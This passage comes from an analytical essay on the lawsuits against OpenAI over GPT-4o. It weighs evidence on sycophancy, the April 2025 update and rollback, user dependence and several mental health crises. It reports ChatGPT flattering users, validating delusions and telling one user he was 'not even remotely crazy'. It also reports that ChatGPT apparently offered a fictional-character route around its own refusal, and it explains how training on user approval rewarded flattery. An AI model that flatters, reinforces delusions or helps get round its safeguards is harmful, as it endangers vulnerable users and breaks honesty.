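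These experiments are better evidence of causation than the correlations with heavy use because the researchers decided who received flattery. They support the plaintiffs' claim that agreement brings users back. But the "dependence" in the title means trust and a stated willingness to return after a short exchange, which is much less than months of reliance by someone in crisis. The high scores for other companies' models also make it harder to argue that the problem was specific to GPT-4o or its hurried launch.

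In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About the same share showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, each figure would represent about 1.2 million people, and the two groups may overlap. The estimates covered ChatGPT as a whole, after GPT-5 had become the default, so they don't measure GPT-4o's effects. They also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's mental health worse, since people who are already suicidal also use it.

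Another comparison in the same publication is more useful to the plaintiffs. Clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm. The plaintiffs would still have to show that OpenAI could have made such improvements while Adam was using GPT-4o.

None of this research can establish why one person died, because it measures averages or counts conversations. A court has to decide how particular replies affected a particular user.

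### Did OpenAI want users to become dependent?

The Raines infer intent mainly from the features themselves and from OpenAI's commercial interests, noting that the company's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. Growth gives a company a motive to make its product engaging, but many products are engaging without being designed to make people emotionally dependent. The Raines quote no internal message or instruction that set dependence as a goal.

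OpenAI's public statements suggest that it did not intend to make users dependent. In February 2023 it warned that too much customisation risked producing "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Its February 2025 Model Spec told the model not to be sycophantic. OpenAI has since said it intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". In October 2025 Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that could act like a friend, but "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing".

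A company's account of its own motives is weak evidence, especially after families have sued it. The earlier warnings also count against OpenAI because they show that it understood the danger of sycophancy before GPT-4o existed. Together with the system card's warning about dependence, they let the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI knew the risks and did too little about them. That would be enough for much of their negligence case, and it is easier to support than the claim that OpenAI set out to make people dependent.

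### OpenAI's answer on causation and misuse

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines on 25 November 2025. It said a full reading of Adam's chats showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

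The Raines' own filing supports the point about Adam's history. The day before he died, he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he "was like 11". This makes it harder to blame ChatGPT for causing his suicidal thoughts. But in California a company can be liable for harm if its product was a substantial factor, even when there were other causes. The Raines' case is largely that ChatGPT made an existing danger worse.

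The referrals don't settle the matter either, because ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given dangerous replies in between. The Raines accept that it sometimes offered crisis resources, but they call these "perfunctory" and say it then carried on with the conversation.

OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In its terms, OpenAI told users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI argued that Adam had also broken its terms by using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures.

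The word "unforeseeable" is hard to defend because OpenAI had written rules for conversations with suicidal users and illustrated them with a sample exchange. The claim that Adam bypassed its safeguards has more support, since the Raines' own filing describes ChatGPT resisting a question until he said he was creating a character. But the Raines say ChatGPT had already suggested this workaround by offering to help if he was asking for a piece of writing.

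The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the answer "disturbing". In a statement quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), he said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI replied to the wider criticism in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), saying that the original complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively and that the court needed the full picture. It submitted the transcripts under seal. OpenAI says that by 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The full transcripts should show what ChatGPT wrote after each referral and who first suggested the fictional character, but they cannot show whether Adam would have lived without ChatGPT.

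## What does the April 2025 rollback show about the allegations?

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. This supports the plaintiffs' claim that OpenAI failed to test the model properly for sycophancy. But Adam Raine died before the withdrawn version was released, so it cannot explain his death, and most of the other crises for which the lawyers give dates peaked weeks or months after OpenAI withdrew it. The version that OpenAI restored is better evidence for the plaintiffs.

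### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users soon complained of absurd praise. In one exchange quoted in software developer Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

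Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Willison noted that OpenAI had not confirmed whether the quick fix removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe". If it did, some of the flattery may have come from that instruction rather than from training.

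### How training made the model more sycophantic

OpenAI starts with a model trained on a large body of text, then trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt and OpenAI rates them using scores called reward signals. Training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

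For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people can also favour replies that agree with them. OpenAI also made other changes, including to memory and to how recent the training data was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

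To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, so training favours the honest reply. If user ratings then add 4 points to the honest reply and 9 to the flattering one, the flattering reply scores higher, 15 to 12, although the main signal has not changed. OpenAI gave no real scores or weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

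OpenAI's two public explanations differ on whether training with users' thumbs ratings was new, which matters to the Raines. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described using the ratings as part of how OpenAI generally trains its models. Three days later, the company called them an additional signal that the update had introduced. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI appeared not to have used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. Both of OpenAI's statements could be true if it had previously used the ratings differently or given them less weight. But if it had also trained earlier versions to win users' approval, the incentive to flatter already existed while Adam was using GPT-4o.

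### Why good results outweighed the testers' doubts

The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests, which covered skills such as maths, coding and conversation. The safety tests focused on malicious users seeking harmful help but also covered questions about subjects such as suicide. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet added that work to its release checks.

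The company also ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of people the new version and looked at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. They seemed to like it. That was weak reassurance, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' approval and the test partly measured the same thing, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well in both training and the test.

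Some staff who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the A/B results, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

That November, The New York Times published a more damaging account, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that engineers had built many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

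This account conflicts with OpenAI's about what testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If those messages still exist, the plaintiffs' lawyers can use them to show how specific the warning was.

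The data on return visits comes closer than anything else public to showing that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to maximise engagement. The company chose a version that brought people back more often, over the objections of its specialists. That doesn't establish that it wanted vulnerable people to become dependent. People also return to useful products, which is how OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong explained the company's interest in return visits. But the commercial pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, sent staff goals that included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

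### How the lawyers use OpenAI's admission

TJLP's lawyers quote OpenAI's explanation as if it described GPT-4o in general, but OpenAI was describing a version that it kept in use for less than a week. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI, Inc*, they write that OpenAI admitted GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". They put the quotation in a passage about the model's lasting features and leave out OpenAI's opening words, "in this update, we focused too much on short-term feedback".

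Later in the same complaint, the lawyers discuss the update directly and say that OpenAI "deliberately adjusted" its training to favour immediate gratification over long-term safety. OpenAI added the new signal deliberately, but it doesn't suggest in either of its posts that it wanted the result. The lawyers also wrongly attribute the results of experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues to "OpenAI's own research".

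The lawyers call the withdrawal a "purported rollback" in both the Irwin and Brooks complaints but give no reason to doubt that it happened. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's reporting supports OpenAI on this point.

### How the eight cases line up with the update

The dates below come from the complaints, from TJLP's case pages and from a press release by the Social Media Victims Law Center (2025).

| Case | Main dates in 2025 | Timing relative to the update |
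|---|---|---|
| Raine | Died 11 April | 13 days before the release began |
| Irwin | Began sharing theories in April; heaviest use 18–22 May | Heaviest use about three weeks after the rollback |
| Brooks | About three weeks in May | Began after the rollback |
| Lacey | Died 1 or 2 June | About a month after |
| Madden | Asking about spirituality by June | Probably after |
| Shamblin | Last conversation 24–25 July | Almost three months after |
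| Enneking | Last conversation 3 August | Over three months after |
| Fox | The press release gives no dates for Joe Ceccanti | Unclear |

Madden's dates are the least certain of those in the table. In Tech Justice Law's *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, her lawyers say ChatGPT manipulated her "throughout 2025", which would include the months before the update. The June date comes from a news story that Creative Collaboration republished as *Lawsuits allege ChatGPT led to suicide, psychosis* (2025).

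The Raine dates leave no such doubt, so the family can use the April update only as evidence of how OpenAI tested its models.

Jacob Irwin's case is less clear-cut. He is a cybersecurity professional with autism, and his lawyers say he had no psychiatric history. Until March 2025 he sent ChatGPT 10 to 20 messages a day about work. In April he began discussing physics, and ChatGPT came to praise his supposed method of faster-than-light travel as one of the most robust "ever proposed". He sent 467 messages on 18 and 19 May, then 1,460 on 21 and 22 May. On 26 May he entered hospital with mania and psychosis. In June a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions". His lawyers count 63 days in hospital by late August, although the stays they list add up to fewer than 60.

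Tech Justice Law Project argues that the rollback did not help Irwin because he had already come to trust ChatGPT completely. This is plausible, since he was using the April update just as he was starting to share his theories, and a few days of extravagant praise could have had lasting effects. But the replies he received in May, when his use was heaviest, came from another version of the model.

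Allan Brooks's case is a better test of GPT-4o without the April update. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, the conversations began in May with a simple question about pi. Brooks spent more than 300 hours in 21 days discussing a supposed mathematical discovery with ChatGPT, and asked it more than 50 times for a reality check. When he asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy." His lawyers say his delusions "coincided" with OpenAI's sycophancy problem, but by their own dates the delusions came after the rollback. If the transcripts are accurate, GPT-4o could still be badly sycophantic without that update.

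Brooks began to doubt the discovery when he described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which estimated the chance that it was real at close to 0%. Gemini was answering without weeks of earlier conversation, so this doesn't prove that it was safer.

Both men's lawyers also say ChatGPT worked well for about two years and then changed without warning in 2025. GPT-4o had been the default model since May 2024, so by their account the men used it for most of a year without serious trouble. That weakens the claim about the rushed launch, because it points more to later updates, or to the expansion of memory on 10 April 2025, than to the week of testing before the launch. Zane Shamblin's lawyers, however, say his conversations intensified after GPT-4o came out.

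### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI said the restored version gave "more balanced responses". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it was a version from late March, known internally as GG, and that it was sycophantic too. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the reporters count GG among those updates. OpenAI restored GG instead of an older version because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

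This helps the plaintiffs more than the withdrawn update does. Adam was probably using GG in the last two weeks of his life, and Brooks and Irwin probably were in May. The decision also suggests that OpenAI accepted some sycophancy in exchange for better performance elsewhere. The amount is harder to judge, because neither of OpenAI's posts includes a sycophancy score for either version, and Altman complained about an irritating manner, not a danger. OpenAI was also testing further fixes, so people in the July and August cases may have used yet another version.

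OpenAI had seen signs of a change before it released HH. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was shedding light on the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to look into them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the reporters that the emails had alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". OpenAI therefore had some warning before Adam died, although Kwon and the reporters describe emails about grand ideas, not suicide.

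### What OpenAI conceded

OpenAI's most useful concession for the plaintiffs is that it had no release test for sycophancy almost a year after launching GPT-4o, even though staff had discussed the risk "for a while". OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody knew how to build such a test, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

OpenAI also said that memory sometimes makes the effects of sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. This is relevant to Irwin because going back to an older model had not erased what ChatGPT stored about him. When he returned to ChatGPT in late July, it greeted him as "you glorious maniac", which his lawyers attribute to its saved memories of his earlier conversations.

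OpenAI did not concede that it wanted users to become dependent or connect the episode to the May 2024 launch. The mistakes it described all date from 2025, when it added the new signal and trusted the A/B results over its testers. More time before the original launch would not have prevented those decisions. It might still have helped, because OpenAI could have built a sycophancy test in 2024 and reused it on every later update.

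OpenAI said, as a partial excuse, that people had not used ChatGPT as much for deeply personal advice a year earlier. That may be true, but OpenAI had warned about emotional reliance in GPT-4o's system card almost nine months before the rollback.

The posts create a separate problem for OpenAI in the later cases. By 2 May, the company had publicly linked sycophancy to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance. It had also promised to treat behavioural problems in a model as grounds for blocking its release. Irwin's crisis was still weeks from its peak, and Lacey, Shamblin and Enneking were alive. The failure-to-warn claims in their cases do not depend on whether the withdrawn update hurt anyone. The lawyers can argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and did not adequately warn users of the restored model. OpenAI can cite its posts as a warning, but many users would never have read them.

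### GPT-4o's replacement and withdrawal

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model on 7 August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described it as less validating and more willing to challenge delusional thinking. That October, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said GPT-5 still could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation.

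Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Altman wrote that removing older models so suddenly had been "a mistake", and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. It withdrew the model from general use in ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. A court order to change GPT-4o would now achieve little, so any order the plaintiffs win would have to cover how OpenAI designs and tests its newer models.
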